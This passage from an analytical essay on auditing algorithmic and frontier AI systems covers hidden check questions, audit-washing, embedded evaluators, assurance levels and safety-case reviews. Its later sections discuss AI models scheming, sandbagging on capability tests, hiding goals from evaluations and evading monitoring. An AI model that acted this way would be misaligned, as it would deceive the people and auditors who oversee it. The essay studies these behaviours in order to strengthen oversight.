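- *k* is the number of check questions
- *q* is the probability that the company can't tell a check question from the others.

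Each check question exposes the company with probability *qm*/*n*, so the probability that none of the *k* questions exposes it is (1 − *qm*/*n*)ᵏ. Suppose a company alters 50 of 1,000 answers (*m* = 50, *n* = 1,000) and the auditor has 20 check questions (*k* = 20). If the company can't recognise any of them, *q* = 1 and the chance of detection is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If it can recognise a fifth of them, the chance falls to 56%. With 50 check questions that the company can't recognise, the chance would be 92%.

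Check questions are much less effective when a company needs to alter only a few answers. In an ordinary audit of 400 cases, split equally between two groups, two altered answers can be enough to hide a gap of one percentage point. Twenty check questions would catch this only about 10% of the time. To have a 95% chance of catching it, the auditor would need to know the true answers to more than 300 of the 400 cases, and would then barely need the company's answers.

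Hiding the 400 cases in a pool of 2,000 makes concealment harder. By Godinot and colleagues' formula, a company that wanted a 95% chance of passing would alter about 220 of the 2,000 answers. Five check questions, with *q* = 0.8, would then have a 37% chance of catching it, compared with 2% in the ordinary audit. The real advantage may be smaller, because the formula counts the alterations needed for one reliable way to pass and doesn't rule out another that needs fewer.

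Godinot and colleagues also calculated detection rates for models trained on data about credit card defaults, reoffending and hate speech. Their protocol often roughly doubled the chance of detection. But in the hate speech data, where the smaller group made up 8% of the pool, the chance of detection remained very small even with 50 check questions. This is a serious weakness, because fairness auditors often look for harm to small groups.

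The protocol also does not prove that the company's answers came from the system it uses. Only the check questions provide evidence of that, and the auditor needs an outside source for the answers to those questions. Hiding the audit therefore makes the outside source more effective but can't replace it.

### Choosing, paying and editing the auditor

A company can also affect what readers learn from an audit without interfering with the evidence. Suppose 100 vendors sell ranking tools, and 50 of the tools have a serious defect. Every auditor is honest, finds the defect 80% of the time and never reports one that isn't there. If each vendor hires one auditor, there will be 60 favourable reports, and 10 of them (one in six) will be about defective tools.

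Now suppose a vendor that gets an unfavourable report can keep it private and hire someone else, up to three auditors in total. If the auditors' mistakes are independent, a defective tool has a 1 − 0.8³ = 49% chance of getting at least one favourable report. About 74 reports will then be favourable, a third of them for defective tools. A favourable report is now much weaker evidence, even though no auditor has acted improperly. Some New York employers already had the freedom to withhold results, since they paid for bias audits and then declined to post them.

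Payment can influence an auditor's judgement. A fee that depends on the result is the most obvious problem, but an auditor on a fixed fee may also soften a finding in the hope of being hired again. Refusing payment doesn't entirely remove the incentive to soften findings. If an evaluator's research depends on access that only a few companies can give, losing that access might matter more than losing a fee.

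Control over scope is harder for readers to notice. A vendor could have its auditors examine sex and race but not disability, and every sentence in the report could still be true. If the vendor can remove confidential details, the auditors may still publish their conclusion but not the evidence for it, so readers have to take more on trust. A right to delay publication can be reasonable when the company needs time to fix a security hole described in the report, but the company can also use it to postpone bad news until after a product launch.

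These pressures mostly push auditors towards findings that favour the company, so an unfavourable finding from an auditor the company chose and paid is more convincing than a favourable one.

*Who Audits the Auditors?* provides some evidence about how auditors work in practice. It drew on a survey of 152 people in the field, 56 of whom had taken part in an audit. Among the auditors:

- 80% had recommended changes that the company did not make
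- 65% said that companies would not commit to fixing problems within a set time
- 37% said that they needed to be able to publish a report and could not.

Of the 43 auditors asked in the survey for a link to their audit process, seven provided documentation of any kind and four provided results. Several said confidentiality agreements with clients limited what they could share.

More independent auditors seemed to have less access. In the survey, 58% of contractors and 50% of auditors with no contract lacked necessary access to data or technical details, while no in-house auditor did. But half of those with no contract said they could always publish their results, while in-house auditors and contractors often could not. The survey predates 2023 and these percentages cover only 12 in-house auditors, 16 contractors and 11 others, so they are a rough guide at best.

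### Audit-washing

Goodman and Trehu argue in the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* that a bad audit can be worse than none. Because there is no agreed definition of an algorithm audit, they say, a company can commission a narrow or undemanding review and advertise that its product has passed an audit. Customers and regulators then assume that somebody has checked for the problems they care about, and check less carefully themselves. Goodman and Trehu call this "audit-washing", by analogy with greenwashing.

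HireVue, which sells software for screening job candidates, hired Cathy O'Neil's auditing company, ORCAA, and then marketed its product as having passed a civil rights audit. Critics questioned the auditors' independence and the audit's scope, and anyone who wanted to read the report had to sign a nondisclosure agreement. ORCAA may have done good work within that scope, but readers who saw only the marketing couldn't tell.

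The US Federal Trade Commission's privacy settlements are another example. They often require the company to get an outside assessment, which measures the company against its own goals. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance, even though courts had ruled against it in several cases during the period covered. Some of those cases suggested that Google had broken federal wiretapping laws.

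Goodman and Trehu's longest example supports their argument less well. In 2018 Facebook, now Meta, commissioned a civil rights audit from a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union and a civil rights lawyer. Their 89-page final report, published in July 2020, called Facebook's approach "too reactive and piecemeal". Facebook promised to adopt more, but not all, of the recommendations. The auditors seem to have been independent in the way that matters most, since they publicly criticised the company that hired them. The audit failed because nobody could make Facebook act on it, which is a different problem from giving the company undeserved credibility.

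These cases show that companies use weak reviews as credentials, but not that a weak audit does more harm than no audit. That depends on how much readers trust the audit and what they would have done without it. For example, a vendor's audit could do a lot of harm if it led an employer to cancel its own tests, but it does little if the employer would have bought the ranking tool anyway.

Goodman and Trehu want every audit to specify who conducted it, what they examined, why, and how. Laws don't always require enough of audits. The EU's Digital Services Act requires outside audits of very large online platforms, but as Goodman and Trehu read it, auditors only verify that a platform assessed its own risks and chose measures that fit its own findings.

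### Evaluators inside the companies

Frontier developers began to offer outsiders much deeper access in the autumn of 2026. In September, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on September 12.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators wanted this. Until recently, a company usually gave them a finished model shortly before its release. By then, the company's staff might have been using the model for months, and it could already have done harm inside the company. Many risks also depend on things outside the model, such as whether the company's monitoring software covers every place where the model runs.

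More than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on September 18. Its conditions are that embedded evaluators have full editorial control, are not owned or governed by frontier companies, have no other significant business with them, take no payment that depends on their findings, and disclose their methods, access and terms. OpenAI published its own list a few days later. According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), the list named four areas for assessors to work on and seven principles, including time for the company to fix problems before publication.

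On September 29, the White House released its Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to bring in independent outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece in Fortune, points out that the accord does not specify who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai's company, Schellman, sells AI assessments and would probably benefit from stricter rules, but the objection is sound. Jin and colleagues found the same problem in the loosely worded standard for DNA software.

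The arrangements that companies have made since then differ considerably.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and period | Six people, with ongoing access | Six weeks from early December | Six people for four months |
| Access | "Employee-like" | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Models, training records and monitoring information, according to OpenAI |
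| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI can request redactions | Apollo publishes reports, and OpenAI can remove confidential information |

METR is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares the METR team to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic writes that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but its other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

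In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a newsletter post from before the access began, Gyges (2026) answers no. Unlike a bank examiner, METR has no legal powers, and Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and too close to the people it examines. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably exclude METR.

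The point about authority seems right. An evaluator that a company can dismiss is a weaker check than a regulator, and METR has been modest about its role, saying in an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. The point about social ties is more debatable. Close ties might well make an evaluator lenient, but METR's sharp criticism of Anthropic's risk report in October 2026 is hard to reconcile with the idea that it simply protects its friends.

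OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Each organisation has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce will assess the tests OpenAI runs for problems such as deception. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides on any requests for more access. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and it can take disagreements to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

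Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. Only the safety committee will see those results. This restriction is especially important because Apollo's main argument for embedding evaluators was that serious risks can arise before release, and the public will learn nothing from Transluce about models at that stage.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it does not meet Altman's pledge, but praises the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them. OpenAI says the programme fulfils its commitments under the White House accord. That may well be true, but the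 accord requires so little that meeting it shows little about the programme.

Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that all these plans are premature. Companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could verify, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Even an independent evaluator with full access would therefore have no clear criteria for an audit. Cotra still thinks outside groups should aim for these roles. One possible reply to the worry is that evaluators are more likely to develop good methods if they can see how the companies work.

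### The dispute over Apollo's assessment

Apollo Research's part of OpenAI's programme ran into trouble within three weeks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had announced that its team would investigate whether models try to subvert the methods that developers use to align and control them. It listed four questions:

- whether training encourages subversion
- whether tests can provoke it
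- whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally
- whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that Apollo would be able to examine models, records of their training and data from monitoring, with computing power and help from OpenAI's staff. According to the same article, Apollo had already said that the terms fell short of what it considers a credible embedded evaluation.

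The two accounts don't directly contradict each other. OpenAI named the kinds of access it would provide, but not how many models or how much of their training Apollo could examine. Someone would need to see the agreed scope and what OpenAI has provided so far to judge which account is right.

If Meinke is right, Apollo might learn whether one stage of training encourages one model to subvert its controls, but it could not say much about the other stages or about how OpenAI uses its models internally. A reader who took a favourable report as a verdict on OpenAI's models in general would be generalising too far. EconoTimes reports that researchers at Nightingale think the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result.

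Outsiders know about the disagreement partly because Apollo had negotiated the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. That right doesn't give Apollo more access, but an evaluator without it might have had to choose between resigning and publishing a narrow report that looked like a broad one.

### Accreditation and an overseer for auditors

Several people have proposed accrediting auditors, so that only those who pass an independent check of their competence and impartiality can do certain work. Desai recommends accreditation where appropriate, along with minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent reviews of auditors' work. Respondents to the survey in *Who Audits the Auditors?* ranked accreditation among their three lowest priorities out of 13, although the paper recommends considering it.

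Accreditation would make it harder for unqualified firms to sell worthless audits, but it would do much less to reduce auditors' dependence on the companies they audit. TÜV Rheinland was an officially recognised certifier when it approved PIP's quality system, and that status gave it no reason to make unannounced visits. An accredited auditor can still have a narrow contract, see only what the company chooses to provide and want to be hired again.

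Accreditation and independence rules also raise practical difficulties. An accreditation body needs to know what a good audit looks like, and if Cotra is right, nobody has settled this for the most serious risks from frontier AI. Strict independence rules could exclude most of the people who know enough to do the work, since many of them have worked at AI companies or have friends there. If the law recognised only accredited auditors, it would need an exception for outsiders such as journalists and academics, who have discovered many of the best-known failures without asking permission.

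A body that oversees auditors could do more. Goodman and Trehu point to financial auditing in the United States. Accountants began organising as a profession around 1900, and after the crash of 1929 Congress required public companies to have their accounts audited. Decades of professional standards did not prevent the Enron accounting scandal, and in 2002 Congress created a nonprofit corporation to oversee auditors. The company still pays the auditor in most financial audits, but the auditor now also answers to that corporation.

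An overseer could check only a sample of audits. If it repeated a random 10% of them, a firm that did 20 careless audits would have an 88% chance of having at least one repeated. The checks would have to be thorough, though, unlike those of New York City's consumer department, which found far fewer potential problems under the hiring law than the State Comptroller did at the same companies.

Goodman and Trehu also describe a proposal by Ben Wagner and colleagues for "auditing intermediaries", which would be independent of both governments and the audited companies. These intermediaries would handle sensitive data and apply consistent methods across countries. They could also assign auditors to companies and pay the auditors from fees collected from every developer. Companies could then no longer shop around for a favourable report, and auditors would have less reason to please them.

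An auditor chosen and paid independently would still depend on the company if all the evidence came from it. The auditor or the overseer would need a legal right to get records from other organisations. For a frontier developer, these might include bills from its cloud computing suppliers, which would provide outside evidence of how much compute it used.

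## What an audit report may conclude

Auditors must decide how strong a conclusion their evidence supports. Suppose two auditors examine the hiring log for the applicant-ranking tool. One writes that the tool met the four-fifths rule, and the other writes that they found no sign of it breaking the rule. An accountant would expect the first auditor to have done considerably more work, even though the two sentences sound alike.

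### Reasonable and limited assurance

Accountants get this distinction from the *International Standard on Assurance Engagements (ISAE) 3000 (Revised)*, issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). The standard covers assurance on subjects other than past financial results, such as a company's emissions or internal controls. It defines two levels of assurance by how much "engagement risk" the auditor accepts, which is the risk of giving a favourable conclusion about information that is materially wrong.

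For *reasonable assurance*, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states an opinion. For the ranking tool, the opinion might read, "In our opinion, the selection rates met the four-fifths rule in all material respects." To support this opinion, an auditor would probably recalculate the rates from the log, compare a sample of entries with the original applications, and confirm who attended the interviews.

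For *limited assurance*, the auditor accepts a higher risk and does less work, mainly asking questions and looking for figures that don't fit together. The auditor then concludes, in a double negative, that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that" the rates broke the rule. An auditor who had done no work could truthfully write this, so the standard requires enough work to make the assurance meaningful.

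The level of assurance can affect how many favourable conclusions are mistaken. As an invented example, suppose 100 employers each state that their hiring met the rule, and 20 of them are wrong. If reasonable-assurance work catches 95% of the wrong statements, the auditors will give 81 favourable conclusions, and 1 will be mistaken. If limited-assurance work catches 60%, they will give 88 favourable conclusions, and 8 will be mistaken.

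The real rates are unknown, and ISAE 3000 sets no percentage for either reasonable or limited assurance. Auditors use professional judgement to decide when the risk is low enough. Reasonable assurance is therefore not equivalent to the 95% confidence that a statistician calculates from a set of tests with no failures.

Under the standard, auditors can rarely reduce the risk to zero at either level of assurance, because they test samples, exercise judgement and rely on evidence that is mostly persuasive rather than conclusive. A higher level also doesn't broaden the criteria. An employer with reasonable assurance that the tool met the four-fifths rule has no more evidence that it picks good supervisors than an employer with limited assurance.

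One report can give reasonable assurance on some statements and limited assurance on others. IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025), a set of model reports for auditors of companies' sustainability disclosures, includes one that combines the two levels. An auditor of the ranking tool could give reasonable assurance on the selection rates, which anyone with the log can recalculate, and limited assurance on the vendor's account of how it trained the tool. Readers would need to track which level applies to which statement.

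### When the opinion is not clean

An auditor who finds a problem, or can't get enough evidence, modifies the conclusion. ISAE 3000 provides for three kinds of modification.

| Conclusion | When an auditor gives it | Example for the ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | The evidence supports the statement in all material respects | The selection rates are right |
| Qualified | There is a material problem, or a material gap in the evidence, but its effects are limited | The rates are right except at one warehouse, which lost its records |
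| Adverse | The statement is wrong in a way that affects the whole of it | The log leaves out most of the women whom the tool rejected |
| Disclaimer | The auditor lacks evidence that could change the whole picture | The employer deleted the log |

A disclaimer means the auditor has no basis for an opinion either way, so it is not a finding that anything is wrong. The employer that deleted its log, for example, may have hired fairly.

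The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. For each obligation, the auditor concludes "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and the European Commission's rules require a reasonable level of assurance. "Positive with comments" means roughly that the platform complied but the auditor recommends improvements. It differs from an accountant's qualified opinion, which reports a real exception, though the two are easy to confuse.

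The auditor then combines these conclusions into an overall opinion, which is negative if any one of them is negative. Suppose two platforms each have 50 obligations. One receives 49 positive conclusions and 1 negative, and the other receives 25 of each. Both get a negative opinion, although an accountant might well have given the first a qualified opinion and the second an adverse one. This rule makes it hard for a platform to use dozens of easy passes to obscure a serious failure, but the overall opinion contains little information, so readers also need the conclusions for the separate obligations.

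The Digital Services Act also requires more than IEEE 1028 does after an audit. If the opinion is not positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures, and the platform has a month to report how it will carry them out or justify not doing so.

Whether a positive opinion covers adequacy depends on how the auditor reads the criteria. The Act requires platforms to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they identify, so the auditor has to consider whether the measures work. But on Goodman and Trehu's narrower reading, the auditor checks only that the measures fit the platform's own findings about risk, so a platform that overlooked a risk could still get a positive opinion.

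### The four AI Assurance Levels

Accountants can offer reasonable assurance partly because they have agreed methods and usually know what records a company should have. Auditors of frontier AI have neither advantage, so Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade an audit largely by how much the auditors had to take on trust. The last column below lists what each level could miss, as inferred from these definitions.

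| Level | What the auditors do | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Rely heavily on information from the company, and mainly assess a particular system | Risks from other systems, and anything the company left out |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risk across the company | A company that falsifies its records consistently |
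| AAL-3 | Take still fewer assumptions for granted, and assess the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Deception by a company that prepares for the audit carefully |
| AAL-4 | Rule out deception by the company large enough to matter | Dangers that neither the company nor the auditors know how to detect |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. They wanted all frontier AI audited to at least that level, and the most advanced developers to aim for AAL-2 soon. They judged that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and asked the leading companies to run early pilots of AAL-3 and later of AAL-4.

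The scale is useful because it makes auditors disclose how much they relied on the company's own information, which readers usually have to guess. An auditor who relied on the breast implant manufacturer PIP's own documents would have been working at roughly AAL-1, and a patient who knew this might have trusted PIP's certificate less.

Even an AAL-4 audit would not establish that a company is safe. An honest developer may be wrong about its own models, so auditors who confirm that nobody deceived them have ruled out only one source of error. The AAL levels also measure something different from the accountants' two levels, since an auditor could have complete access to a company and still do only limited work with it.

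METR, the nonprofit evaluator, has since run the most relevant pilots. Three of its staff co-wrote the AAL proposal. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over one month. This assessment probably fits AAL-2 better than AAL-1, since METR used non-public information to assess how the companies used AI internally. In a progress report that June, METR (2026) wrote that broad analysis and deep access had let it put an upper limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. It also considered repeated assessments of a whole company much more promising than assessing each model at its public release.

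Later in the year METR got deeper access to one company, Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR did not label the assessment a pilot of AAL-3 or AAL-4. It could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR and Anthropic's researchers were quite unsure how to combine it.

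The AALs describe only how much the auditors could check. A reader of the October assessment can check much less. Cotra, who worked on another METR investigation, argues that evaluators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. Outsiders would still have to trust that the evaluators were not lying, but would not have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. They could also tell competent evaluators from lenient ones. This argument is especially strong when evidence has several plausible interpretations, as METR found, because another expert might reasonably have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence.

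Companies have legitimate secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the board, executives and sometimes regulators, and a redacted version to the public. Someone outside the audit team could then check the reasoning, but a board has its own reasons to prefer a favourable reading.

### Arguing for safety itself

An auditor can report with great confidence that a company met weak criteria. A *safety case* instead starts with a claim about safety, such as that the risk of a certain harm is below an acceptable limit, and its author has to show that the evidence supports that claim. Engineers already use safety cases for nuclear plants, including Sizewell B.

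Suppose the vendor of the ranking tool claims that at this employer, fewer than 1 in 200 qualified applicants lose an interview through the tool's errors. The evidence might be a clean result on 598 qualified applicants. But the vendor would also have to argue that:

- the 598 were typical of people who apply for the job
- the people who looked for errors would have recognised one
- the employer still uses the version and cut-off that the vendor tested.

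Critics look for *defeaters*, which are reasons the claim might be false or the evidence might not support it. For example, perhaps none of the 598 used screen-reading software. The vendor must then answer the defeater, or admit that a doubt remains and explain why the risk is acceptable.

Safety cases therefore expose questions that a conformance auditor can leave to someone else. People must still judge what risk is acceptable, and the company that wants to sell the product usually writes the safety case. A long, well-organised argument may also persuade readers more than its evidence justifies.

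### The review of DeepMind's safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) tests one of these arguments, Google DeepMind's case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by *scheming*. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the model's developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months.

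DeepMind's argument has two steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth, at the level of the most skilled humans, and situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and where it is running.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, because it did poorly on tests designed to measure them.

If both steps are true, the model can't cause severe harm by scheming, and DeepMind doesn't have to show that the model has good intentions. Barrett and colleagues thought this claim was clearer and easier to defend than one about alignment. They also praised DeepMind for publishing its tests and being unusually open about possible weaknesses.

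The reviewers were much less satisfied with the details. DeepMind did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers used their own definition, a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties. The case covered "internal deployment" but did not make clear whether this meant one research team or a company with about 185,000 employees. Nor did it make clear whether "the model" included any tools and memory attached to it. These gaps make it hard to know what would refute the case.

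#### Whether severe harm requires stealth

DeepMind supported its first step partly by comparing the model with human employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need comparable skill to do so. Barrett and colleagues found that DeepMind labelled its evidence for this "threat modelling and examples" but provided neither, and they considered the argument an intuitive analogy.

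They also offered two counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In each case, one bad change got past the ordinary controls without anyone needing to be stealthy.

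CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severity. Both incidents were accidents, and someone trying to do the same thing deliberately might have to hide more. Still, a saboteur who needs to get only one harmful change through review could do great damage before anyone investigated, and would not need to stay hidden afterwards. DeepMind would have to show that Google's controls prevent this, and the reviewers found no adequate description of those controls.

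#### From failed tests to inability

The second step depends on what failing a test shows about a model's abilities. Barrett and colleagues found moderate support for the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably demonstrate top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in real use. They reached the same conclusions about situational awareness.

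One reason was that the stealth tests were less independent than their number suggested, so several failures might have had a single cause. The reviewers also pointed out that DeepMind had not ruled out *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can.

A simple calculation shows how much these doubts can matter. Suppose a model fails five stealth tests. A model incapable of stealth would fail all five, while a capable one would fail each test 30% of the time, perhaps because it lacked the right tools.

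| Assumption about a model that has the ability | Chance that it fails all five | How much the result lowers the odds of ability |
|---|---|---|
| Its failures are independent | 0.3⁵ = 0.24% | By a factor of about 400 |
| The tests measure the same skill, so it passes or fails them all together | 30% | By a factor of about 3 |
| Its failures are independent, but there is a 10% chance that it fails all five on purpose | About 10% | By a factor of about 10 |

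Adding more tests would greatly strengthen the result in the top row. It would hardly help in the other two, because a model that is hiding its ability can fail the added tests just as easily.

The same problem affects the apparent margin for error in DeepMind's argument, which needs the model to lack only one of the two abilities. Suppose DeepMind is 90% confident that the model lacks stealth and 90% confident that it lacks situational awareness. If mistakes about the two are independent, the chance that the model has both is only 1%, but it could be as high as 10% if a sandbagging model would fool both sets of tests at once.

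Barrett and colleagues did not publish numbers like these for the real tests, because any they chose would have been highly subjective. The two reviewers who tried to weigh the evidence formally found the exercise valuable but the results not directly useful. They concluded more broadly that tests of a model's behaviour alone can't provide enough assurance for a decision with such severe possible consequences. They also wanted evidence about DeepMind's development process and organisation.

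#### How damaging the review is

DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project and had a chance to comment on a draft of the review. The review's main text reports no reply from the company.

The best defence of DeepMind's case is probably that the reviewers held it to a standard it may never have been meant to meet. They judged it as support for a deployment decision, though they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or published it as exploratory research. They also deliberately set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counteract authors' tendency to look for supporting evidence, and reviewers who do this will find more faults than neutral ones would. Finally, they criticised DeepMind for giving no proof that the model wasn't sandbagging, which nobody can currently give, although they could fairly have asked for a rough limit on the chance of it.

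This defence answers the complaints about missing documents better than those about the inference. Even a research paper shouldn't infer an inability from a handful of related tests without considering other reasons the model might have failed them. The reviewers showed that DeepMind's conclusion was stronger than its evidence supported, but they did not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could scheme successfully.

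### Accepting a conclusion and rejecting its support

METR (2026) drew this distinction in May. Anthropic had argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. Part of its evidence was an internal survey about how people used the model. METR objected that the survey was small, that its questions were too coarse, and that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no", and its argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

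METR agreed that the risk was very low but called the evidence in Anthropic's original report "inadequate to establish this". It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only had that evidence. It agreed because its own tests suggested that the model could not do research independently in key fields, and because others had by then used the model for some time and no public reports had emerged of it automating such a field.

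An auditor can consistently accept a claim and reject the argument for it. If the vendor of the ranking tool argued that 2 + 2 = 4 because its customers were satisfied, an auditor would do both. The distinction matters when a company plans to reuse an argument, because a survey that led to the right conclusion about one model by luck may lead to the wrong one about the next, when there might be no other evidence to correct it.

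#### Anthropic's August report

Even careful conclusions about risk come without guarantees. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers several ways in which its models could cause a catastrophe. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" in its previous report to "low". Anthropic also revised its rating for a category of chemical and biological risk after discovering that one of its safety filters had had a gap for eleven months. It had not known about the gap when it made its earlier assessment.

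Anthropic builds its argument about misalignment from eight claims. Some of them are about the models:

- they are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the abilities they would need to do harm unnoticed
- the expected harm from forms of misalignment that Anthropic knows about is low
- severe misalignment that is present in all situations, and that Anthropic has not noticed, is very unlikely.

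Other claims are about what would happen if a model were misaligned, for example that Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. The argument therefore has several layers and may still hold if one fails, which makes it stronger than an argument that relies only on the model being unable to cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic gives four reasons for considering hidden, pervasive misalignment "very unlikely": its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately designed training to go wrong, the particular training it used, and its tests of the models' alignment. Each reason alone supports at most "unlikely", and two support only "somewhat unlikely". Together they support "very unlikely" only if they are reasonably independent. If a model could hide its goals from this year's tests, its predecessor might have done the same with last year's, so the evidence from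 experience and the evidence from testing could be wrong for the same reason. Anthropic lists a related limitation, which is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

#### METR's October review

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed as their best guess that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

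Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not yet have the employee-like access that METR later received. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but the reviewers say that it made no redactions and that they changed no conclusions in response to its comments. Even so, reviewers who see only a company's own account can more easily identify weaknesses in its argument than determine whether its safeguards work.

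METR (2026) had already raised the doubt about detection in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement with the report was over how likely the company's alignment tests were to catch a misaligned model. If a test misses half of all misaligned models, passing it only halves the odds that a model is misaligned.

How long a finding of low risk holds depends on why the risk is low. If a model is safe because it can't do much harm, the finding no longer applies once a more capable model replaces it. If it is safe because training gave it good aims or because monitoring would stop it, the finding has a better chance of holding for its successors. In METR's review, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was low, mostly on the grounds that the model couldn't do much harm. Anthropic is trying to make its models more capable, so that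 finding may not hold for next year's models.

#### Low risk without clear conformance

METR later reviewed another part of the August report, using much more non-public information. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, assessed risk separately from conformance. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold by then.

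Anthropic's models may therefore have crossed a line in its own policy without posing much risk, which is an unusual way for conformance and safety to differ. The DNA laboratories, by contrast, met their standard without showing that the software worked well. An early warning threshold is supposed to be crossed before the danger arrives, since a later warning would be useless. A report on the models that gave a single overall verdict would have left out either the possible crossing or the low risk.

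### Two conclusions about the ranking tool

Brundage and colleagues recommend that every audit report set out its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Suppose the auditors of the ranking tool recalculated the selection rates from all 1,000 applications, checked the log against the original forms, read the code that the vendor supplied and drew 100 log entries at random. They could defend this conclusion:

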